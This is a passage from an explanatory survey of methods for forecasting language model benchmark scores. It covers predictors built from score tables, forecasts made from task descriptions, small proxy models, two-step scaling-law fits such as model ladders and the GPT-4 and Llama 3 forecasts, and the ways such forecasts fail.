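The results in the first column are easy to predict because most hidden records have near-copies among the visible ones. The 51 models and 313 subtasks form about 16,000 pairs, so each pair has about 3.5 records on average, which differ only in the number of examples in the prompt. If a model scored 0.18 on a subtask with one example and 0.22 with three, then 0.20 is a good guess for two. Such a forecast is rarely useful, because whoever ran the first two tests could easily run the third.

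The test in the last column is closer to the situation of a developer who has tested a new family on part of BIG-bench and wants to estimate the rest. The researchers chose a third of the families and a third of the tasks, and hid every result of those families on those tasks. The predictor still saw the same families on other tasks, and other families on the same tasks. The neural network's typical error rose from 0.05 to 0.08, and the boosted trees, which had matched it before, now did worse.

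Factorization did badly here even though it beat boosted trees on most of the language grids. Ye and colleagues suggested that the grid loses information. It treats each size of PaLM as an unrelated row, so factorization cannot use trends across sizes, whereas trees and neural networks take the number of parameters as an input. All these methods lack information about training data and architecture, which regressions on openly documented models can include.

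The hidden model is not larger than every visible one in any of these three tests. When Ye and colleagues hid all results for the largest GPT-3 model, R² was 0.70. For the largest PaLM model, it was 0.15, with a typical error of 0.27. PaLM came in only three sizes, so two were left to show its trend. Adding a tenth of the large model's results to the visible records raised R² to 0.88 for GPT-3 and 0.68 for PaLM.

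### Emergent tasks and false alarms

On the random split, R² was 0.94 for tasks that other researchers had labeled emergent and 0.95 for the rest. A set of modified arithmetic problems, a standard example of a sudden jump in performance, was among the most predictable tasks.

The predictor could learn roughly where the jump occurs from visible records of other models, or other numbers of examples in the prompt, for which the score had already jumped. It could then apply this to a neighboring case, so its success doesn't mean that anyone could have forecast the jump before it happened. Ye and colleagues thought that predicting a jump from a description of the task alone would still be hard.

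The predictor also sometimes forecast a sudden rise where the real scores stayed flat. Ye and colleagues found several such cases among the worst predictions when they hid whole family–task pairs, and they concluded that overestimation was a common mistake. It is unclear how common, because they had picked the cases with the lowest R². Even modest errors produce a low R² when the real scores barely vary, so flat tasks were likely to be picked.

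### Which tasks should a developer run?

If some results predict others, a developer can run a few well-chosen tests and estimate the rest. Ye and colleagues searched for the set of BIG-bench tasks that best predicted results on the rest for a new model family. In one method, they drew 5,000 random sets of a given size, fitted a predictor with each, and kept the best set.

BIG-bench Hard is a popular selection of 24 subtasks chosen for their difficulty. A set of eight tasks from the search predicted the remaining scores as well as BIG-bench Hard did, and so did sets of 16 tasks drawn at random. In one case, estimates based on BIG-bench Hard put the wrong model ahead. They had a 2-billion-parameter BIG-G model winning on 20% of tasks and a GPT-3 model winning on 10%, with ties on the others. In the full results, the BIG-G model won on 14% and the GPT-3 model on 30%.

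BIG-bench Hard wasn't designed for this purpose, though it is still worth running for anyone who cares about the most difficult problems. For estimating performance on everything else, variety seems to matter more than difficulty. Ye and colleagues grouped tasks by the numbers their neural network had learned for each one, then took the task nearest the center of each group. This worked about as well as the search or better, without trying thousands of sets.

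Xia and colleagues had found the same for languages. In several of their tasks, a predictor fitted to five well-chosen datasets was about as accurate on the others as one fitted to most of the records in the main test. The best sets mixed language families and sizes of training data. For bilingual dictionaries, the five language pairs that researchers reported most often all paired English with German, Spanish or French. A predictor fitted to those five had an RMSE of 43.44 on the other pairs, about twice the error of guessing the average in the main test.

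### A grid of current models

The additive formula with an interaction term is still in use. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) built a predictor called BenchPress from a table of published scores for 84 recent models and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled. They first transform each percentage score s into ln(s/(100 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. On the new scale, a rise from 95% to 97% is more than six times as large as a rise from 50% to 52%. The transformation also keeps predictions for strong models on easy tests from exceeding 100%.

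Each model and benchmark needs only two interaction numbers, because a few underlying factors account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. The researchers kept only one configuration of each model and one version of each benchmark, since near-copies would have made the test trivially easy. When they hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. The median is a forgiving measure, though, because it does not reflect the size of the errors in the worse half.

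They also simulated the release of new models. For each of 27 models, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the others. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The last figure understates the error, because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 30 known scores, ten of the 30 errors would be zero, and the median would fall near the fifth-smallest of the 20 real errors.

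### When the task exists only as a description

Every method so far needs features or scores for the task. Someone planning a new benchmark may have only a written description of it, and a user with an unusual request has only the instruction.

In *Third-Party Language Model Performance Prediction from Instruction*, Nadkarni, Wang and Smith (2024) trained language models to predict another model's score on a task from the task's instruction. These other models included GPT-4 and several versions of the open model LLaMA. The researchers scored their answers by exact match and by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

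Typical errors were around 20 points out of 100 or higher. RoBERTa, a small language model, did no better than guessing the average. For GPT-4's exact-match scores, the larger version of RoBERTa had an RMSE of 37.2, compared with 36.4 for guessing the average. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA did better on exact match, with an RMSE of 22.4, but on ROUGE-L it was barely better than guessing the average. Exact match may have been easier to predict because an instruction shows whether the answer should be a single word or a paragraph, and a paragraph almost never matches its reference exactly.

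The predictors had only about 95 tasks to learn from. Adding instructions from BIG-bench made little difference, so a shortage of examples may not fully explain their errors. Nadkarni and colleagues also found that stronger models' scores were harder to predict, apparently because they varied more.

A large language model needs no such training, since the text it learned from already includes a great deal about tests and their results. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and wrote a description of each experiment, leaving out the dataset's name and all results. They asked other models to forecast the scores from these descriptions. GPT-5 had a mean absolute error of 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 on results from 2025. Guessing the average score gave errors of 21.4 and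 23.0. Seven doctoral students who read some of the same descriptions had an error of 19.6, only two points lower than guessing the average on those items.

GPT-5 might have remembered published results. To reduce that risk, the researchers also collected 79 results from newly released papers and requested forecasts before search engines had indexed the papers. The error was 15.0, compared with 25.5 for the average, so memory of the results cannot explain most of the advantage. Access to search is a bigger risk, because about 70% of the source papers were identifiable in an early trial where GPT-5 could use its own web search.

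An average error of 15 points is too large for most decisions about a single score. If the forecast is 60, the actual score could easily be 45 or 75. Forecasts are more useful for comparing experiments. When two experiments differed only in which part of a dataset they covered, GPT-5 identified the harder part far more often than chance, especially when the real gap was large. Qwen3-32B, an open model, had an average error about five points higher than GPT-5's, but the share of pairs it ordered correctly was nearly 20 percentage points lower. A researcher with ten ideas for a benchmark could compare forecasts to decide which to build first.

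Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors in forecasts of accuracy. In about a third, the forecast stayed too close to the score for random guessing. In another third, it underestimated how mistakes add up over several steps. The experiment descriptions used for the forecasts came from finished papers, which probably contain more detail than an early plan, so forecasts for real proposals may be less accurate.

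Knowing the names of the models and the benchmark can make a forecast more accurate. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models on a benchmark and asked it to predict the score of a sixth. Its median error was 3.50 points with the real names and 4.70 without them. BenchPress, which uses no names, had a median error of 4.63 points on the same scores. Some of the gain from names may come from memorized leaderboards, and that part would not carry over to a model or benchmark that nobody has written about.

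### Small models' scores as features

A developer who has the dataset can learn more by running a small model on it. *ProxyLM* (Anugraha, Winata and colleagues, 2024) added the scores of such proxy models to NLPerf's features and again fitted boosted trees. The aim was to predict how well M2M100 and NLLB, two translation models with more than a billion parameters each, would do after fine-tuning (further training on data for one task). The proxies were a 100-million-parameter model trained from scratch, a 330-million-parameter model with and without fine-tuning, and the large model itself without fine-tuning.

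For translation to and from English, the average RMSE fell from 9.39 with NLPerf's features alone to 3.89 with all four proxies. The gain was largest for languages missing from the records. When the researchers left out one language at a time, the RMSE for NLLB fell from 12.92 to 4.94. A proxy's score reflects noisy text, an unusual subject or a language poorly covered in pretraining, even if nobody has thought of a feature to describe them.

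NLPerf's features alone gave the most accurate predictions in one setting, with NLLB, eight Indonesian regional languages and a random split. Their RMSE was 1.11, and adding the proxies raised it to 1.56. When the researchers held out a whole language from the same data, the features alone had an RMSE of 8.28, and adding the proxies lowered it to 3.79. The random split again made the predictor look much more accurate than it would be on a new language.

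The gain was smaller on the task of recognizing what users want from a voice assistant, tested in 51 languages. Using proxies with 135 to 560 million parameters cut the average RMSE of predictions for two 8-billion-parameter models from 0.078 to 0.058.

Proxies take more computation than looking up old records, because someone has to run them on every new dataset. Anugraha and colleagues reported that their smallest proxies were up to 37 times faster than fine-tuning and testing the large model. But the forecasts that needed the least computation were less accurate. On translation to and from English, the 100-million-parameter proxy alone gave an average RMSE of 7.47, nearly twice the error of all four proxies together. Using only the large model without fine-tuning gave 5.25. This avoids the training but still requires running the large model on the test.

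## Can small models forecast a larger model's task score?

To forecast the score of a model larger than any it has trained, a developer usually trains a series of small models with the same recipe, finds how their results change with size and data, and extends the trend. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the traditional approach as forecasting the large model's loss, then converting that loss into a task score. Loss is a useful middle step because it improves smoothly even in models that score no better than chance on the task, so every small model helps to fit the loss trend.

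### The two-step method

The forecaster trains small models with different numbers of parameters N and training tokens D, and fits the standard scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to their pretraining loss or task loss. The second step compares the small models' loss with their accuracy and fits an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid:

accuracy = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

Here c is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 with four options. At high loss the fraction is close to zero, so accuracy stays close to c. As loss falls, accuracy climbs toward 1. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between c and 1, and k sets how steep the climb is. To forecast the large model's accuracy, its N and D go into the first formula and the resulting loss goes into the second.

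For example, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, fitted these two formulas for MMLU:

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

accuracy = 0.26 + 0.74 / (1 + exp(4.83(L − 0.62)))

The researchers estimated the accuracy floor from the data and got 0.26, close to chance. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion training tokens, the first formula gives 0.45 + 0.208 + 0.095 ≈ 0.753, and the second converts this to an accuracy of 51.5%. The real model scored about 49%. The researchers' own forecast missed by only 0.6 points because they used unrounded constants. Rounding the constants to two decimals can move the forecast by two or three points.

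### How a loss error becomes a score error

The damage from an error in the first step depends on where the model sits on the curve. Take this invented sigmoid:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(8(L − 0.9)))

Suppose the forecast loss is 0.05 too high:

| True loss | Accuracy at the true loss | Accuracy at the forecast loss | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.987 | 0.980 | 0.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 6.8 |
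| 1.40 | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.4 |

The curve is steepest at L₀, where a small error in the loss forecast produces an accuracy error about (1 − c)k/4 times as large, which is 1.5 times here. To forecast accuracy within one percentage point there, the developer would have to forecast loss within about 0.007, which is less than 1% of the loss.

The flat bottom of the curve causes a different problem. If every small model has a loss above 1.40, their true accuracies lie between 25% and 26.4%. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score by about 1.4 points. The small models' scores therefore contain almost no information about k or L₀, so many different curves fit them equally well.

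Errors in the two steps can also cancel. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, Bhagia and colleagues predicted their 7-billion-parameter model's loss with an error of 11.4%. The second step, which predicts accuracy from loss, had an error of 4.3% when given the true loss. Together, the two steps predicted accuracy with an error of only 1.8%. Developers should therefore check each step separately, since the errors may not cancel at the next model size.

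### The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. Shortly after training began, the company forecast GPT-4's final loss on its internal code, using models with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. The forecast was accurate. It also forecast pass rates on HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions, from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. A pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. The formula was

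−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α/C^k

for training compute C. This skips the separate loss step, but the left side behaves much like a loss. Hu and colleagues' formula for success rates has the same shape, with model size in place of compute.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because it could not estimate a pass rate for small models that never solved them. It sorted the remaining problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its forecasts before training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the other forecasts were almost as good. For the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

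Recording the forecasts in advance makes them stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterward. But they don't forecast the full HumanEval score, because they leave out the 15 problems where a new ability is most likely to appear, and because an average logarithm does not determine an average score. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average logarithm as two with pass rates of 30% each, but the first pair's average score is 50% and the second pair's is 30%. Grouping problems of similar difficulty reduces this ambiguity.

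*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the two-step method to forecast the ARC Challenge score of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Meta trained small models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations each. It found the best model size at each compute budget and fitted a linear relation between compute and loss on the correct answers. It then fitted a sigmoid relating that loss to accuracy, adding older Llama 2 models trained with more compute. The 405-billion-parameter model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small models, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

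This is an impressive distance to extrapolate, but the result covers only one benchmark. The Llama 2 models also made the second step, predicting accuracy from loss, easier because they provided accuracy data at lower losses. To use them, Meta had to assume that a given loss corresponds to the same accuracy in both families, even though Llama 2 had different training data and a different tokenizer. A developer without an older family of strong models would have to extrapolate both curves.

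### Averages are easier to forecast than single tasks

Developers often train a small model on more text than would be best for the training budget, because a small model is cheaper to run afterward. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested whether forecasts still work for such over-trained models. They trained 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three bodies of web text. Training on about 20 tokens per parameter was near the best use of compute, and their most over-trained models were trained on 640 tokens per parameter.

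They rewrote the scaling law in terms of compute, C = 6ND, and tokens per parameter, M = D/N. If α and β are equal, it becomes

L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) / C^η

where η is half of α. Over-training changes the quantity in brackets but not the exponent on C. The avoidable part of the loss should therefore shrink at the same rate with compute, however over-trained the models are. The measured curves were close to this. Using about 300 times less compute than the targets, Gadre and colleagues forecast two losses within 0.7%. One target was a 1.4-billion-parameter model with 900 billion training tokens, and the other was a 6.9-billion-parameter model with 138 billion.

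For the second step they fitted the average error rate over 17 tasks to loss on general web text:

error rate = ε − k·exp(−γL)

With models trained on the RedPajama dataset, the predicted error rate was off by a relative 0.05% for the larger target and 3.6% for the over-trained target. The 0.05% figure must be partly luck. On the other two training datasets, the forecasts for the larger target were off by 0.14% and 2.94%. The 0.05% also rose to 10.64% when the researchers removed the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the second fit. That model had accounted for most of the compute used to make the forecast.

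Single tasks were much harder to forecast. For the larger target, the relative error on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a scene continues, was 26%, 80% or 82%, depending on the training data. If the actual error rate were 30%, a relative error of 80% would put the forecast off by 24 percentage points. On ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, the relative error ranged from 5% to 29%.

Averaging across tasks helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If forecasts for 17 tasks are typically off by 5 points, and the errors are independent, their average is typically off by 5/√17, or about 1.2 points. An error shared by all the tasks, such as one caused by a wrong loss forecast, does not cancel. Gadre and colleagues had also chosen tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored 10 points above chance, so scores had already begun to rise at small scale. A forecast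 of the average is useful for judging a model's general quality, but not for determining whether it can do a particular job.

### A ladder of small models

Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict scores on individual tasks, which is harder. Their targets were two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion parameters and about 5 trillion tokens. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models on the same data, combining four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four training lengths, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Training the ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ operations, which is 3.2% of the 7B model's compute, 1.3% of the 13B model's, and just under 1% of the two together.

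The table gives the errors in percentage points. The middle step was either task loss or loss on C4, a collection of general web text.

| Test | Questions | 7B, task loss | 13B, task loss | 7B, general loss | 13B, general loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
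| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The forecasts based on task loss were within about two points on the first four tests, which is close enough for most planning. Part of the miss on OpenBookQA could be chance, since sampling 500 questions gives a standard error of about 2.2 points. The ARC forecasts were far too low, and sampling error can't explain misses of 10 points on ARC-Challenge, where the standard error is only about 1.4.

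Much of the error on ARC came from the first step, which forecast too high a loss. For the 7B model, the forecast loss was off by 7.0% on ARC-Challenge and 13.3% on ARC-Easy, against 1.3% on MMLU. The fitted exponent for model size may explain part of this. It is 0.79 on ARC-Challenge, so the benefit of size fades quickly. Going from 1.3 to 6.9 billion parameters lowers the forecast loss there by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 on MMLU, where the exponent is 0.23.

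A simpler formula based on total compute cut the error in predicting the 7B model's loss to 2.4% on ARC-Challenge and 5.3% on ARC-Easy, but raised it to 4.3% on MMLU. The formula with five constants may have fit noise in the ARC results because it had only 16 finished runs to fit.

Bhagia and colleagues also attributed forecast errors to noise. They measured how much task loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Across ten tests, this variation correlated at 0.82 with the size of the second step's error for the 7B model. But Winogrande had by far the noisiest loss and the largest error, and without it the correlation in their figures falls to about 0.33. Checkpoint noise is easy to measure and worth reporting, but it only weakly predicts which forecasts will fail.

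The same ladder gave larger errors for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens, which used more than 200 times the ladder's compute. Forecasts for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa were still within three points of the actual scores. Shrinking the ladder reduced accuracy more. When the researchers cut its compute to 0.1% of the 7B model's, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. They found that, for a fixed compute budget, using larger ladder models improved forecasts more than training for longer.

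The forecast also depends on the test format. The researchers scored a question by comparing the loss on the full text of each answer. In the more familiar format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter, and small models guess at random. To forecast MMLU in that format, the researchers had to fit the second step to checkpoints of the target models, using about the first half of the 7B run and the first quarter of the 13B run. The errors were below half a point, but the developer had already spent much of the training money by then.

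### Choosing the middle step and the checkpoints

Task loss seems the natural choice for the middle step because it measures the answers the developer cares about. In the ladder results, it had lower error than general loss on MMLU, HellaSwag, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA for both models. General loss had the lower average error over the eight tests because it did much better on ARC. Bhagia and colleagues still recommended task loss, because it did better on the largest and least noisy tests and because general web text may have little in common with a new task.

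*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* also shows that forecast accuracy depends heavily on the test. Its experiments extended accuracy curves within a single OLMo-3-7B training run. On ARC Challenge, forecasts from general loss had an RMSE of 0.13, against 0.07 for a sigmoid fitted to the number of training steps. On ARC-Easy, general loss did best, with an RMSE of 0.001 against 0.036.

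Neither loss accounts for the wrong options, which help determine whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly. Bhagia and colleagues tried a third measure that does. Given its true value, the second step had an average relative error of 2.75% instead of 3.6%. But a middle step also has to be predictable from small models, and this measure was hard to forecast. Its values also fell in a very narrow range. On PIQA, which has two options, 0.69 corresponded to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy. On MMLU, the complete forecasts missed by 9.0 and 10.4 points, compared with 0.6 and 0.3 for task loss.

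Skipping the middle step and fitting accuracy directly to model size and data made the ladder's forecasts even worse, with average errors above 30 points. However, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* presents a one-step formula that worked for models of up to 17 billion parameters.

The first step needs finished runs, because developers lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which lowers the loss. A half-finished long run therefore tends to have a higher loss than a complete run with the same compute. The second step can also use checkpoints from unfinished runs, as long as accuracy depends mainly on loss. Including these checkpoints gave Bhagia and colleagues about 1,400 data points from 16 ladder runs. They dropped the first tenth of each run and averaged neighboring checkpoints to reduce noise.

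In *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept a checkpoint only if its loss had improved and its score was at least 5 points above chance. For these checkpoints, a straight line from general loss to score worked better than a sigmoid. The line has no floor, so it gives weak models impossibly low scores, but the researchers needed it only for strong ones.

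The researchers trained 12 models, from 43 million to 3 billion parameters, and forecast six benchmarks, including HellaSwag, ARC Challenge and HumanEval. The relative errors were within 5% for a 7B model and 10% for a 13B model. However, by the researchers' figures, the small models used about 22% as much compute as the 7B target and 12% as much as the 13B target. The Allen Institute's ladder used much less compute relative to its targets, which makes the error figures hard to compare.

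Even these small models all scored at chance on MMLU, so Chen and colleagues had to use checkpoints of the 7B model to forecast the 13B model's score, with an error of 3.54%. They also tried Meta's method on their own data, but it failed. They suggested that Meta had succeeded because it had many Llama 2 checkpoints for the second step and had spent more compute on its small models. A version of their method for mixtures of training data uses separate losses for different kinds of text.

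Averaging loss over all tokens may discard useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curves with a neural network that takes as input the losses on individual tokens and the accuracy so far. The network's mean absolute error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves, a type of sigmoid.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent forecast by a developer comes from Marin, an open project for building language models. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes one model in Marin's 2026 Delphi series. The largest model in the series had 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. Marin published a forecast of its final loss in advance, based on runs that used 300 times less compute, and the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

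Marin also forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K (school math problems). The accuracy of the loss forecast does not extend to these scores. The smaller Delphi models scored too close to chance to show how task accuracy depends on loss, so Marin fitted that relationship using other developers' models. As with Llama 3, the forecast therefore relies on different model families having the same task accuracy at the same loss.

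van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, used the Delphi models to test another way around the floor. The largest model gets 25.9% on GSM8K. A sigmoid fitted directly from compute to accuracy, using models with at most 10²⁰ operations, forecast a score 13 points too low. Adding models with up to 10²² operations, a tenth of the target's compute, reduced the miss by only one point.

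To solve this, they made the test easier by a controlled amount, either by giving models part of a worked solution or by mixing in the predictions of a stronger model that could see the solution. They then fitted one sigmoid relating the score to both compute and the amount of help, and used it to forecast the score without help. Suppose a certain hint improves scores as much as 100 times more compute would. The score of a model trained with 10²⁰ operations and given that hint is then an estimate of what a model trained with 10²² operations would score without it.

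With hints from the stronger model, the forecast for GSM8K from the same small models was within 3 points. Hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across Delphi and several families of finished models, on GSM8K and two harder tests. Using several random seeds at each size instead of one reduced the average error on Delphi from 10.2 points to 3.3.

These tests predicted results that already existed. They are weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance, because researchers can adjust a method after seeing how it does. The method also needs a worked solution to every problem, and the most accurate version needs a stronger model with the same tokenizer, which a developer training the world's strongest model may not have.

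*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used back-tests to measure how far pass rates can be forecast beyond the compute of the fitted models. On one benchmark, the forecasts were useful when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI and Meta forecast across compute differences of more than 1,000 times, but OpenAI left out the hardest problems and Meta could draw on an older family of large models.

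## How often do forecasts from scale fail?

Estimates of how often forecasts fail depend heavily on what researchers count as a failure. Lourie, Hu and Cho found in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) that scores followed a simple, predictable curve on only 39% of tasks. Other researchers have forecast larger models' scores with average errors of two to six points.

### Irregular curves

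Lourie and colleagues reused the results of Gadre and colleagues rather than training new models. Gadre and colleagues had forecast average performance on 17 tasks where small models already scored above chance, while Lourie and colleagues examined 46 tasks individually.

They compared each task's scores with validation loss, which is loss on text kept out of training. A task counted as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, for example

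score = a·exp(c·x) + b

where x measures how badly the model predicts the validation text. They gave no numerical cutoff for "close". Eighteen tasks qualified, and the other 28 fell into five groups:

- inverse: scores fell as the loss improved
- nonmonotonic: scores changed direction
- noisy: scores improved but were widely scattered
- trendless: scores showed no clear pattern
- breakthrough: scores followed an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extend from its flat part

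Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of curves but did not hide the largest models' scores and try to predict them, so their results don't mean that 61% of forecasts fail. If every model scores about 25% on a task, the task is trendless but very easy to forecast. The two-step method routinely fits S-shaped curves, so it might also handle some of the breakthrough tasks once the small models' scores have started to rise. A task with a smooth curve can still produce a bad forecast if the curve bends later.

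### Reversals caused by the yardstick

Lourie and colleagues also showed that the choice of validation text can change which training data looks better. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, and measured validation loss on either C4 or a collection of code in 100 programming languages. These invented figures show how the choice can matter:

| | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama |
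|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag score | 50% | 50% |
| Loss on web text | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Loss on code | 2.4 | 1.4 |

The C4 and RedPajama models have the same HellaSwag score and the same loss on web text, so they look equally good at turning low loss into a high score. If loss is measured on code instead, the C4 model looks better, because it reaches that score with a much higher loss. RedPajama contains a lot of code, which lowers a model's loss on code but probably does little for its HellaSwag score.

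The real HellaSwag results followed this pattern. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the order reversed. RedPajama looked better than C4 when the validation text was C4, but worse when the validation text was code. A developer using these curves to choose training data could therefore pick either dataset, depending on the validation text. The problem is less serious for someone who only wants to extend a curve to a larger model, using the same training data and validation text.

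Test format matters too. Ten tasks appeared in both Gadre and colleagues' experiments and those of Magnusson and colleagues. To put the results on the same scale, Lourie and colleagues measured the C4 loss of 200 checkpoints from the second group. Three of the ten tasks showed clearly different trends:

- CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in the others.
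- BoolQ had no visible trend in Magnusson and colleagues' results, because their models covered only a narrow range of losses.
- MMLU scores rose in both, but the curves had different shapes and different amounts of noise.

The two groups used CommonsenseQA tests with different numbers of answer options, as well as different prompts and model architectures, so it's hard to say what caused the change. Lourie and colleagues left one of the ten tasks, Social IQa, out of their analysis because one version of the testing software had the wrong answer key. Faults in the test, rather than scale, may cause some irregular curves.

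### Hiding the larger models

In a back-test, researchers measure forecast error by fitting a curve to the scores of weaker models and comparing its predictions with the scores of stronger models that already exist. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) describes back-tests on BIG-bench and MMLU, using models of 36 sizes from 11 architectures. The largest model used about 100,000 times the compute of the smallest.

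Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated each model's loss from its size and amount of training data, then fitted a sigmoid relating loss to score. The mean absolute error for whole benchmarks was 6 percentage points when predicting across a tenfold increase in compute, and it grew with larger increases. Since the models came from different developers, part of the error probably comes from differences in data and design that the loss estimate doesn't account for.

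Individual BIG-bench tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but some, especially multiple-choice tasks, had much larger errors. The forecasts still beat a baseline that used each task's average score. Steep rises in score were the hardest to predict, because weak models' scores showed little sign of them. Epoch AI suggested that earlier researchers had found scores unpredictable partly because they looked at only a few models.

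These models are all from 2023 or earlier, but the back-tests are still useful because they give separate results for average scores and single tasks and show how far ahead each forecast was made.

### Noise in the training runs

Even a perfect forecast of the trend would miss some scores, because a model's scores fluctuate during training. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tracked seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. Scores rose over the long run but kept fluctuating between checkpoints in every category of task except translation.

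For the 13-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of scores over the last fifth of training ranged from 0.5 to 2.9 points across eight categories. If checkpoints vary independently around a stable average, then with a standard deviation of 2.9, two neighboring checkpoints differ by about three points on average. The overall score was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, because a rise in one category often offset a fall in another. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

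When a forecast for a single task misses by two points, the cause may be chance variation between checkpoints. Nishida and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging the parameters of the most recent checkpoints into one model. If the checkpoints are close together, the combined model's score is roughly the average of their scores. When a new checkpoint replaces the oldest of ten and scores three points higher, that average rises by only 0.3 points.

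In one setting, averaging cut the standard deviation of the overall score from 0.6 to 0.4 points and raised the score from 47.7 to 48.3. The approximation explains the greater stability but not the higher score, so combining parameters seems to have an extra benefit. Nishida and colleagues tried a majority vote among checkpoints on multiple-choice questions. This also made the answers more stable, but every checkpoint in the vote has to answer every question.

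Poorly chosen training settings add another kind of noise, which affects small models most. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations, a scaling law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Among 4-million-parameter models, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters.

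Forecasts far beyond the data were unreliable even with careful tuning. When the researchers fitted separate curves to different samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mainly because their estimates of the lowest possible loss varied widely. Any task forecast that relies on such a loss curve will include this error.

### One recipe and one formula

The strongest evidence for predictability comes from experiments in which developers keep the training recipe fixed. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski and colleagues at Apple fitted accuracy directly to training compute, without predicting loss first. Their 130 experiments used models of up to 17 billion parameters and about 350 billion training tokens. The main training mix was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% math.

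They first rescaled accuracy so that chance became 0 and a perfect score became 1:

Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, they then fitted

−ln(Q) = A/C^α

where C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose a model scores 47.5% on a four-option test after 10²⁰ operations, and one with ten times the compute scores 62.5%. Their values of Q are 0.30 and 0.50, and −ln(Q) falls from 1.20 to 0.69. Another tenfold increase should reduce it by the same factor, to 0.40. That gives a Q of 0.67 and an accuracy of about 75%.

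Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict scores for runs with up to 6.7 times more. The mean absolute error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. On LBPP, a coding test with low scores, the error of 1.5 points was 13% of the score.

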